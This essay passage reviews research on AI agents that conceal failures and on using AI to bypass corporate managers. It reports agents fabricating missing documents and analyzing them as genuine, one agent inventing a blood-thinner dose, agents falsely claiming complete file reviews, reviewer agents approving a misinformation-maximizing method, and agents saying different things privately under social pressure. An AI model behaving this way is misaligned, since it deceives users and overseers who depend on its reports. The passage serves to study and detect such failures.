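Some agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and analyzed it as if it were genuine. On average, this happened in 45% of the tasks where the document did not exist and in 22% of those where the download tool was missing. GPT-5 also wrote substitute files but labeled them as synthetic, so the researchers counted it as honest. In one log, an agent looking for the dose of a blood thinner recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose.

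These rates apply only to tasks that have already gone wrong. If an agent fails at 5% of its ordinary tasks and hides 62.5% of those failures, then out of 1,000 tasks, 950 succeed and the agent hides about 31 of the 50 failures. A task reported as successful therefore still has a 3.2% chance of having failed, compared with 5% before the report, so the report is not much more reassuring than silence from employees who rarely report problems.

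Agents hid failures more often when they had to answer in a fixed format, such as the multiple choice used in many tasks. When the researchers dropped this requirement for three of the models, the share of hidden failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95% to 72.5% and from 87.5% to 52.5%. A project manager who has to pick a status color can report trouble by picking red, but an agent limited to options A to D has no way to report that it could not open a file.

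The researchers also told the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual. Misleading reports fell from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50% and from 78% to 30%. So one extra sentence in the instructions can prevent many hidden failures, but a user who adds it still can't assume that a report of success is accurate.

### Newer models and longer tasks

By the time *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026, newer models had replaced most of those it tested. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of the newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. This time the agents could do what the user asked, which was to review a collection of files, for instance to look for security faults in a billing service, and describe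 how they had done it.

In 67.9% of 1,140 reviews, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though the researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent ended by falsely claiming that it had covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Together, these two outcomes made up from 59% of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok 4.6 seldom made a false claim, but it did not mention the gap in two-thirds of its incomplete reviews.

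The researchers had planted faults in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the faults, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to check the files. That can make their reports safer for a leader than a false claim of a complete review, even though they missed more faults.

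Smyth and colleagues found that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce this behavior, so they made the collections larger and more complex. Their rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and probably overstate the problem for short ones. They also refined the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made Claude models look worse.

Delegation did not solve the problem. When the researchers required six of the models to share the work with other agents, more reviews covered every file, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed close to 100% for the GPT models. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them," much as the manager relied on Ines's email when writing "testing complete, minor open items."

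AI companies publish the results of their own tests in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 summarized its coding work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the file reviews, Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs, or 75%. Both figures can be right because they come from different tasks, but a buyer who saw only the first would trust the model too much. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), another account of the same system card, Anthropic examined 886 sessions of its own staff's work with Mythos 5 and found that the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

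OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. OpenAI's experience supports the warning. After an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. That may be why GPT-5 never hid the fact that a file did not exist in the 2025 tests. But as Smyth and colleagues point out, the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Training a model to admit that a tool is broken may not teach it to admit that it stopped early.

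Hidden failures also occur in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between software developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one conversation, an agent reported repairing a database with missing tables, but the developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's new code had discarded every command for creating the tables because each command began with a comment. The 37% includes reports with a single unsupported claim, so it doesn't mean that more than a third of the work failed.

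### True summaries that change the decision

A summary can mislead a leader even if every sentence in it is true. Ines found that all forty heaters passed the official test, but also that three safety switches stuck over the weekend. A summary that mentions only the test result would be accurate, but the leader wouldn't learn about the faulty switches.

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss by testing whether a summary leads to the same decision as the full text, a criterion they call information fidelity. They had GPT-5.4 mini shorten 300 discussions of results from large American companies' quarterly filings, each to about 4% of its length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the full text or the summary and decided whether the company's prospects were bad, neutral or good.

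The summary changed the decision for 31.5% of the filings. Some of this was noise, since running the same model on the same full text again changed the decision for 7%. For transcripts of executives' earnings calls with investors, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

The summaries lost much of the context in the filings. The researchers divided each filing into single facts and separated headline facts, such as a rise in sales, from the contextual facts needed to interpret them, such as that the rise was smaller than expected. Contextual facts made up 25% of the filings but only 9% of the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed a decision, 37% of those decisions changed back. Adding the same number of random or routine facts reversed only 16% to 19%. Missing context was therefore an important cause of the changed decisions, but not the only one.

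Asking for the caveats and comparisons that make each point understandable reduced the rate of changed decisions from 31.5% to 21.2%. In a more elaborate method, two different models each wrote a summary, and an agent checked their disagreements against the filing before choosing one. This lowered the rate to 19.5%, though the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Even 19.5% is nearly three times the rate from rereading.

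Models made the decisions in this experiment. A human analyst who already knows the company might notice a missing caveat, or might read the summary in thirty seconds and miss it. Some evidence from outside the experiment is consistent with its results. In a commercial product that forecasts share returns, forecasts were less accurate with ordinary summaries than with the full documents, but 8.3% more accurate with the checked summaries.

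Models can also drop the limits on scientific findings, turning "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients." *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the originals. Where summaries by human experts were also available, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the AI versions. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made such generalizations more likely. But summaries by GPT-3.5 and three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect, so the problem varies by model, and a company can test for it before choosing one.

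The same applies to slant. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) studied one-sentence news summaries from 27 older systems. Large models such as GPT-4 often interpreted the events more than human writers did, while smaller models and models trained specifically on such summaries did so less. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), four small or older models changed the emotional tone of a text in 21.86% of cases.

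These distortions vary in direction more than human ones do. Employees usually make bad news sound better, so an experienced executive can assume things are somewhat worse than the report suggests. The summaries that Alessa and colleagues studied tended to make enthusiastic product reviews sound neutral, but they made some news interviews sound more negative and others less so. In the financial experiment, some models' summaries made companies look better and others' made them look worse. An executive can't correct for such a bias unless she has tested the model she uses.

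### Dissenters left off the email

Several agents could in principle correct each other's omissions. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this with teams of agents that had different roles and a common goal. In ten of their 12 tasks, the team acted as a consultancy, with managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. The researchers based these ten tasks on cases in which American regulators took action against companies. In the other two, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

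Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents served the business goal better than a single agent did but scored lower on ethics. The table shows the difference in ethics scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Single agents sometimes refused the work, and those refusals received a perfect ethics score, but they explained only about a fifth of the consultancy gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

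The emails suggest how this happened. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but colleagues working on narrower jobs ignored them and then left them off later emails. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mainly from those that had gone along with the plan. The young consultant who worried about becoming "an outcast in the family" feared similar treatment. The agents didn't need to bear a grudge to exclude objectors, because a colleague that won't contribute to a cost estimate is little help to the agent that has to finish it.

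Review by other agents failed too. On one run of the news task, an agent devised a method that would recommend as much misinformation as possible, and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced method, but it approved the request without mentioning that the two conflicted. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and signed off. A leader told that a second agent had checked the work would have trusted it more for no good reason.

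With the newer model, Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on two of the three tasks, so teams of agents don't inevitably lose dissent. On the news task, single agents and teams both became more ethical, but the gap stayed the same size. The researchers found no general gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini. This offers limited reassurance, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5 mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

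Agents also lose correct answers to factual questions. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyzed 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, among agents mostly running fairly small models. In 94.9% of these debates, the agents failed to make or keep a correction, which is almost true by definition when a debate ends wrongly. Reasoning errors were equally common in these debates and in 500 successful ones, at 35%, but agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and only 20% of the successful ones. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger teams more often suppressed a correct minority. Giving agents a way to look up evidence roughly halved the failure rate on two sets of questions.

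### What agents write off the record

When people stay silent at work, what they think differs from what they tell their superiors. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for a similar gap. Two agents spent five rounds discussing a decision, such as whether a junior researcher and a senior professor should submit a manuscript early. Before each public statement, the agent gave an answer that the researchers described as confidential and never showed to the other agent.

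Without further pressure, an agent's public and private answers supported different decisions about 3% of the time. When one agent had a reason to please the other, such as a large grant that depended on their relationship, the rate rose to about 40%. Under this added pressure, the rate was 9% for Claude Opus 4.6, between 60% and 67% for GPT-5.4 and above 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some private answers explicitly gave career risk as the reason for agreeing in public.

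An agent has no career, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the private answers as the models' true beliefs. Human writing contains many junior researchers who flatter a professor and complain afterwards, so a model trained on it may be continuing a familiar story. The word "confidential" can't explain the whole effect, because the researchers used it in every condition and the answers rarely differed without the added pressure. Whatever the explanation, if a company gives an agent the role of a junior analyst whose budget depends on the sales director, the agent may defer to the director.

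### Similar reports from different causes

Guo and colleagues suggest two causes for these results. Developers train models to give answers that look helpful and complete, and this training pushes them towards such answers even when the information is missing. An agent may also treat a tool's error message as a minor glitch, because the message is just another line of text. Fear is a poor explanation for most of the results, since nobody threatened the agents that invented files, and they would have faced no consequences for reporting a missing tool.

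Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could produce false claims of completion. A grader who sees only the final report may reward a convincing claim as much as finished work, and may even mark down a report that admits a gap. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so short that the model always finished them. Training would then have rewarded doing the work and claiming to have done it equally, and the difference would have appeared only when the work became long and tedious. The researchers tested neither explanation, but they could rule out a related tendency, flattering users by agreeing with them, because their instructions expressed no opinion to agree with.

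The closest human parallel is probably ambition, as at Nokia, where a software executive lost responsibilities to people who promised faster delivery. Narrow roles are another shared cause. GM's engineers discussed a key without thinking about airbags, and an AI agent that handles only the financial projections may never consider whether the plan is legal.

Some remedies for human silence will not work for AI models, because the causes differ. A promise of protection may persuade Ines to write more bluntly, but it won't restore a caveat that a model left out to keep a summary short. Getting a second opinion also takes more care with models, because two copies of one model lack the different experience that two managers bring to a report and may miss the same thing. Pitre and colleagues found that teams running a single model communicated more smoothly than mixed teams but more often failed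 to correct mistakes.

Agents do have one advantage over employees, which is that their actions usually leave a complete record. No such record exists of the three days in which Tomas turned a red report green. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses an AI model to compare each claim in an agent's report with the record of its actions. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing accurate and inaccurate reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers asked it to find false claims without telling it what kinds to look for.

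Such a check has to confirm that a claim matches the test it describes, not just that it appears somewhere in the record. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI research agents, distinguishes invented numbers from real numbers that an agent attributes to the wrong experiment. Suppose an agent reports that none of forty heaters failed the weekend test, but takes the zero from the eight-hour test. A checker that searched the record for a test with forty heaters and no failures would find the eight-hour test.

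## AI that bypasses managers: whether it can bring leaders what people do not say

The AI systems in those tests worked inside a reporting chain. Some executives want to use AI to remove most of the chain instead, so that a leader can get answers straight from the company's records.

### A company that anyone can question

The fullest case for using AI to bypass managers is *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, published in March 2026 by Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia who sits on Block's board. They argue that companies need layers of management because one person can manage only about three to eight others, so somebody has to carry information between the groups. Block's employees work remotely, and their decisions, plans, code and discussions already exist as files and messages. An AI system could use these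 to maintain a "company world model," a constantly updated record of what each team is building and what is holding it up. Any employee could ask it questions, and Block would need no permanent middle managers.

In Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, an interview with both men, Dorsey says leaders now depend on people to tell them things, and that politics, emotions or empathy sometimes stop people from doing so. He had at most about five people between himself and any employee, and wanted to cut that to two or three within the year. Ideally, he would have all 6,000 employees report to him. If every manager has the same number of subordinates, a company of 6,000 needs about four per manager with five layers between top and bottom, and about 18 with two layers. Eighteen is more than twice the limit in the essay, so the plan works only if the system takes over much of the managers' listening.

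Block has since reported mainly on its speed. It had laid off about 40% of its staff a few weeks before the essay appeared (Munis (2026), *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*). In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and shipping products faster with nearly half its staff gone (Adams (2026), *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Faster shipping is weak evidence about whether warnings reach leaders, since a company can also ship faster because fewer people are left to object. In July, Block released Buzz, a workspace that employees share with AI agents and that logs each agent's actions under that agent's identity (PYMNTS (2026), *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees*). In October, Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, predicted that more companies would put agents on their organization charts, but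 added that agents "need more context" (Rogelberg (2026), *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*).

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has tried a smaller version. The Decoder's *Meta boss Zuckerberg reportedly builds personal AI agent and plans flatter hierarchies* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that he was building an agent that already fetched him information he would normally have requested through several layers of staff. Zillman (2026) noted in March, in *What Mark Zuckerberg's AI sidekick could teach CEOs about leading by example*, that few details were available.

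More is known about the reorganization around it. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation from August, describes a plan to replace teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people. A single unit head would oversee 30 to 50 staff, with no middle managers. Zuckerberg called off a second round of layoffs in May, but at least 11 units had adopted pods by June. In July he told employees that AI agents had not advanced as fast as he had expected.

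### What the records contain

Some of the warnings in earlier cases were written down but never reached the people who needed them. The chief project engineer of Boeing's 737 MAX said he had not known about the test pilot's slow response to MCAS. At GM, some engineers had information about the key, others knew when the airbags lost power, and the lawyers had the crash reports. An AI system with access to all three groups' files might have connected them years before anyone visited a salvage yard. It could also have found the bulletin from which GM had removed the word "stall," because it can match descriptions that use different words.

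Records can also reveal a problem that no employee has reported. Dorsey and Botha put great weight on customers' payments, which they call more honest than survey answers. Block's system would show a sudden rise in refunds without anyone having to risk speaking up. But if a heater can catch fire, the records may not show the problem until after a house has burned.

Someone still has to ask the right question, unless the system raises problems unprompted. Boeing's chief engineer, for example, would have had to think of asking about pilots' reaction times. Dorsey himself thinks it is harder to make such a system proactive than to collect the data.

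Records of work can also give a false picture of progress. At Meta, changes to the code of internal platforms rose 220% in a year, according to a post by the chief technology officer, while changes that reached users rose only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%. A system that measured progress by the amount of new code would have made the year look better to a leader than it was.

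People also know things they never write down. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, reports talking to Meta teams whose key engineers had moved to labeling data for AI training. Those engineers took critical knowledge with them, although their code and messages presumably stayed behind. Even where the law requires records, people may avoid creating them. In September 2022, American regulators fined a group of Wall Street firms about $1.8 billion because employees had discussed business by text and WhatsApp and the firms had failed to preserve the messages. Many of those employees probably used their own phones for convenience, but an AI system would still have missed their conversations.

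### Writing for a reader at the top

Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who wanted images of Columbia's wing, wrote a blunt email but never sent it. A system with access to unsent drafts could have found it in time, but once NASA's engineers knew the system could read their drafts, many would have stopped writing such emails.

In a study published in 2012, Ethan Bernstein examined how workers at a huge Chinese phone factory behaved when their superiors could see everything they did. The workers had found quicker ways to assemble the phones, but they went back to the official method whenever managers watched. When Bernstein had curtains put around some of the production lines, their output rose by 10% to 15%. The workers were hiding improvements, which should be much easier to reveal than faults.

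Employees at a company like Block have another reason to be careful about what they write. In the Sequoia interview, Dorsey admits that Block made mistakes in choosing how many people to lay off, and he expects such decisions to be easier once more of the company is "legible." If leaders can use the same records to find problems and to help decide whom to lay off, an engineer will think about how her messages look before she writes that her project is failing.

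Nobody seems to have measured how much people hold back from an AI system that their leader can question. The nearest recent case is Meta's Model Capability Initiative, which began in April 2026. It recorded American employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and occasional screenshots to train AI agents, and was unrelated to Zuckerberg's own agent. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* found deep concern among employees, even though Meta had promised not to use the data in performance reviews. In early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026).

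On June 22, Meta suspended its employee mouse-tracking program because anyone in the company could have read sensitive data from it (The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026)). The exposed files included private conversations and performance data, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta said it had no sign that employees had looked at them improperly. Even so, a company can't guarantee who will read what employees say unless it keeps the data secure.

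Yet Meta's employees posted many complaints on the internal network, and some confronted the chief technology officer directly. Favorable answers in the staff survey fell from 74% to 55%, which suggests that people were still willing to answer critically. Monitoring evidently doesn't stop people from voicing a grievance that thousands of colleagues share, but an engineer who alone knows about three faulty switches would be easy to identify as the source of a report.

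An AI system that reads incomplete records could still tell a leader more than a long chain of managers does. Suppose 60% of serious problems leave a written trace and the system finds 80% of those. The leader then hears about 48% of serious problems, compared with 17% through the five-layer chain. If people respond by writing down only half as many problems, she hears about 24%, which is still more than through the chain. But this calculation treats all problems alike. People would probably stop writing about the most frightening problems first, and their colleagues would lose those notes too.

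### Whether people tell a machine more

Alternatively, an AI system could ask employees what they know. Bond and Anderson's participants hesitated to report a failing score only when they thought the recipient could see them. Employees who give bad news to an AI system don't have to deliver it face to face.

Several experiments suggest that people reveal more to computers. In a study published in 1998, Charles Turner and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,700 American males aged 15 to 19 to answer sensitive questions either on paper or on a computer that read them aloud through headphones. Both groups answered in private, so the study compared a computer with paper, not with an interviewer. On paper, 1.5% reported having had sex with another male, compared with 5.5% on the computer.

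In a 2014 study, Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people talk about themselves with an animated interviewer on a screen, leading some to believe that a computer was running it and others that a person was. Those who thought it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Because everyone spoke to the same character, the difference comes from the apparent absence of a human listener.

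Anonymity can also make people more candid, so Lucas and colleagues tried to separate its effect from that of having no person present in a 2017 study of American service members. A small group returning from Afghanistan reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to an animated interviewer than on either the military's official form, which goes on their record, or an anonymous version of it. Anonymity therefore can't explain the whole difference. In a larger second study, the difference between the interviewer and the anonymous form fell just short of statistical significance. The interviewer was also designed to build rapport, which a form can't do, so a friendly conversation may have helped as much as the absence of a person.

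More recent AI interviewers can hold a conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel with about 70,000 job applicants, 78% of those who could choose preferred an AI interviewer to a human one, and the AI interviews produced more information relevant to hiring. Similarly, if Ines mentioned "some variation in cut-off behaviour," an AI interviewer could immediately ask how many heaters were affected and what happens when a switch sticks.

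None of these people were reporting on their own boss to a system their employer owned. Talking to a machine can spare an employee embarrassment, but she may still fear retaliation if a manager can read the transcript. Hard garbling protects employees even if a manager sees their answers, but a detailed conversation is likely to identify the speaker even without her name. For example, if only one technician tested the heaters over a weekend, describing that test would reveal who was speaking. AI interviews therefore seem most promising for people who stay silent out of awkwardness or because they think their concern is too vague, and least promising for those who fear for their jobs.

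People may also stay silent because they think speaking up is futile. Tamme and Levin point out that a manager who listens both learns something and shows respect, and that an AI system might be better at gathering information but worse at showing respect. They propose to test this at a consulting firm by randomly assigning about 2,000 consultants to no structured listening, a survey with a human coach, or a weekly conversation with an AI agent. Over three to six months, they would count the suggestions people made and the firm adopted, and track well-being and performance ratings.

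Tamme and Levin's study proposal, written in February 2026 and accepted by a Berlin conference for that October, contains no results. The study could reveal a good deal about what consultants know but don't write down, because only about 19% of the firm's existing surveys in a sampled month contained any written comment. It would also distinguish ideas from warnings. But the human condition centers on a survey and the AI condition on a conversation, so if consultants told the AI more, the researchers couldn't be sure they wouldn't have told a person just as much in a weekly talk.

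### Who should receive the warning

A system that reports only to the chief executive would help a chief executive who doesn't know about the stuck switches, but not one who is hiding them, as Elizabeth Holmes hid the problems at Theranos. Directors, or somebody else outside the chief executive's control, need to receive some warnings directly.

| Who receives the warnings | When it helps most | Main costs |
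|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Managers below have softened or misfiled a problem | She can bury the warning and identify its source |
| Board committee | The chief executive is the obstacle | Directors have little time or expertise to check false alarms |
| Independent safety office | A warning needs expert checking | It may depend on executives for money, and may overlook problems outside its field |

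False alarms make it harder to choose who should receive the alerts. Suppose a company has 1,000 projects and ten have a serious hidden problem. A system that flags nine of those ten, and wrongly flags 5% of the others, produces about 59 alerts, nine of them real. A board committee that spends eight hours a year on the alerts has about eight minutes for each. Six safety engineers who need a day per alert could check them all in two weeks. A chief executive could hand the alerts to her managers, but they include the people who classified the switch problem as a durability issue.

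Even if the 2026 Boeing ruling makes directors less afraid of receiving reports, a board could still decide it does not want a system that raises 50 false alarms a year.

Privacy depends on what the system may read as well as on who receives the result. A safety office could use test data, customer complaints and repair records without access to private messages. It would miss a concern that Ines mentioned only in a chat with a colleague, but she could still chat freely, and the colleague might encourage her to report the concern.

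Under a sensible arrangement, the system would send alerts to the safety office for checking, and the board committee would see all of them, including those the office dismissed. The chief executive could see the findings but not change the list or the system's instructions. A determined executive could still keep incriminating records out of the system.

### What managers contribute

The managers these plans would remove do more than carry messages. In *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, written with Julio Ottino, Uzzi (2026) distinguishes the friction of meetings and approvals, which AI can usefully reduce, from the friction between people who see a problem differently. When a question passes through several layers of management, somebody may challenge its premise or remember that the company tried the same thing three years ago. An AI agent that has learned from the leader's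 questions may instead repeat her assumptions back to her more persuasively.

They suggest that leaders use AI as a sparring partner that argues against the leaders' position. That resembles appointing a devil's advocate, and sincere dissenters did better than appointed ones in the experiments. The AI can also argue only from what it can read, whereas a manager who finds the phrase "minor open items" strange can walk to the laboratory and ask about it.

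Managers also need time to listen. If the head of a Meta unit held weekly one-to-one meetings with 40 people, like those in the Novartis trial, they would take 20 hours a week at half an hour each. A company that removes its middle managers may therefore lose one of the few remedies for fear supported by a randomized trial, just as it relies more on what employees are willing to write down.

### Why a shared model is not a second channel

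Dorsey imagines that Block's directors could also question the company's system whenever they liked, instead of waiting for quarterly slides. They would then not have to rely on what executives chose to present. But if the chief executive uses the same system, the directors' answers are not an independent check on the chief executive's.

Suppose again that the system finds 48% of serious problems. Two equally good, independent systems would together find 73% (1 − 0.52 × 0.52), but two people who question the same system still learn about only 48%, apart from any luck in how they phrase their questions. If the committee's decision about the heater is recorded as a durability issue, the chief executive and the directors may both ask about safety problems and both get a reassuring reply, which will make them feel surer than either would have alone.

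Managers are a partly separate source of warnings. If the system alone delivers 48% of warnings and a five-layer management chain delivers 17%, a leader with both would receive about 57% (1 − 0.83 × 0.52), provided the two fail independently. Much of that gain disappears if managers start using the same system to write their reports, because a fault the system misses will also be missing from their reports.

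A real second channel would need different records, such as customers' complaints or an outside laboratory's tests, and someone other than the chief executive to decide what goes into it. A different AI model would help too, but it couldn't supply information that nobody recorded. A director who doubted the reassuring answer about the heater would do better to visit the laboratory and ask Ines what she had left out of her email.
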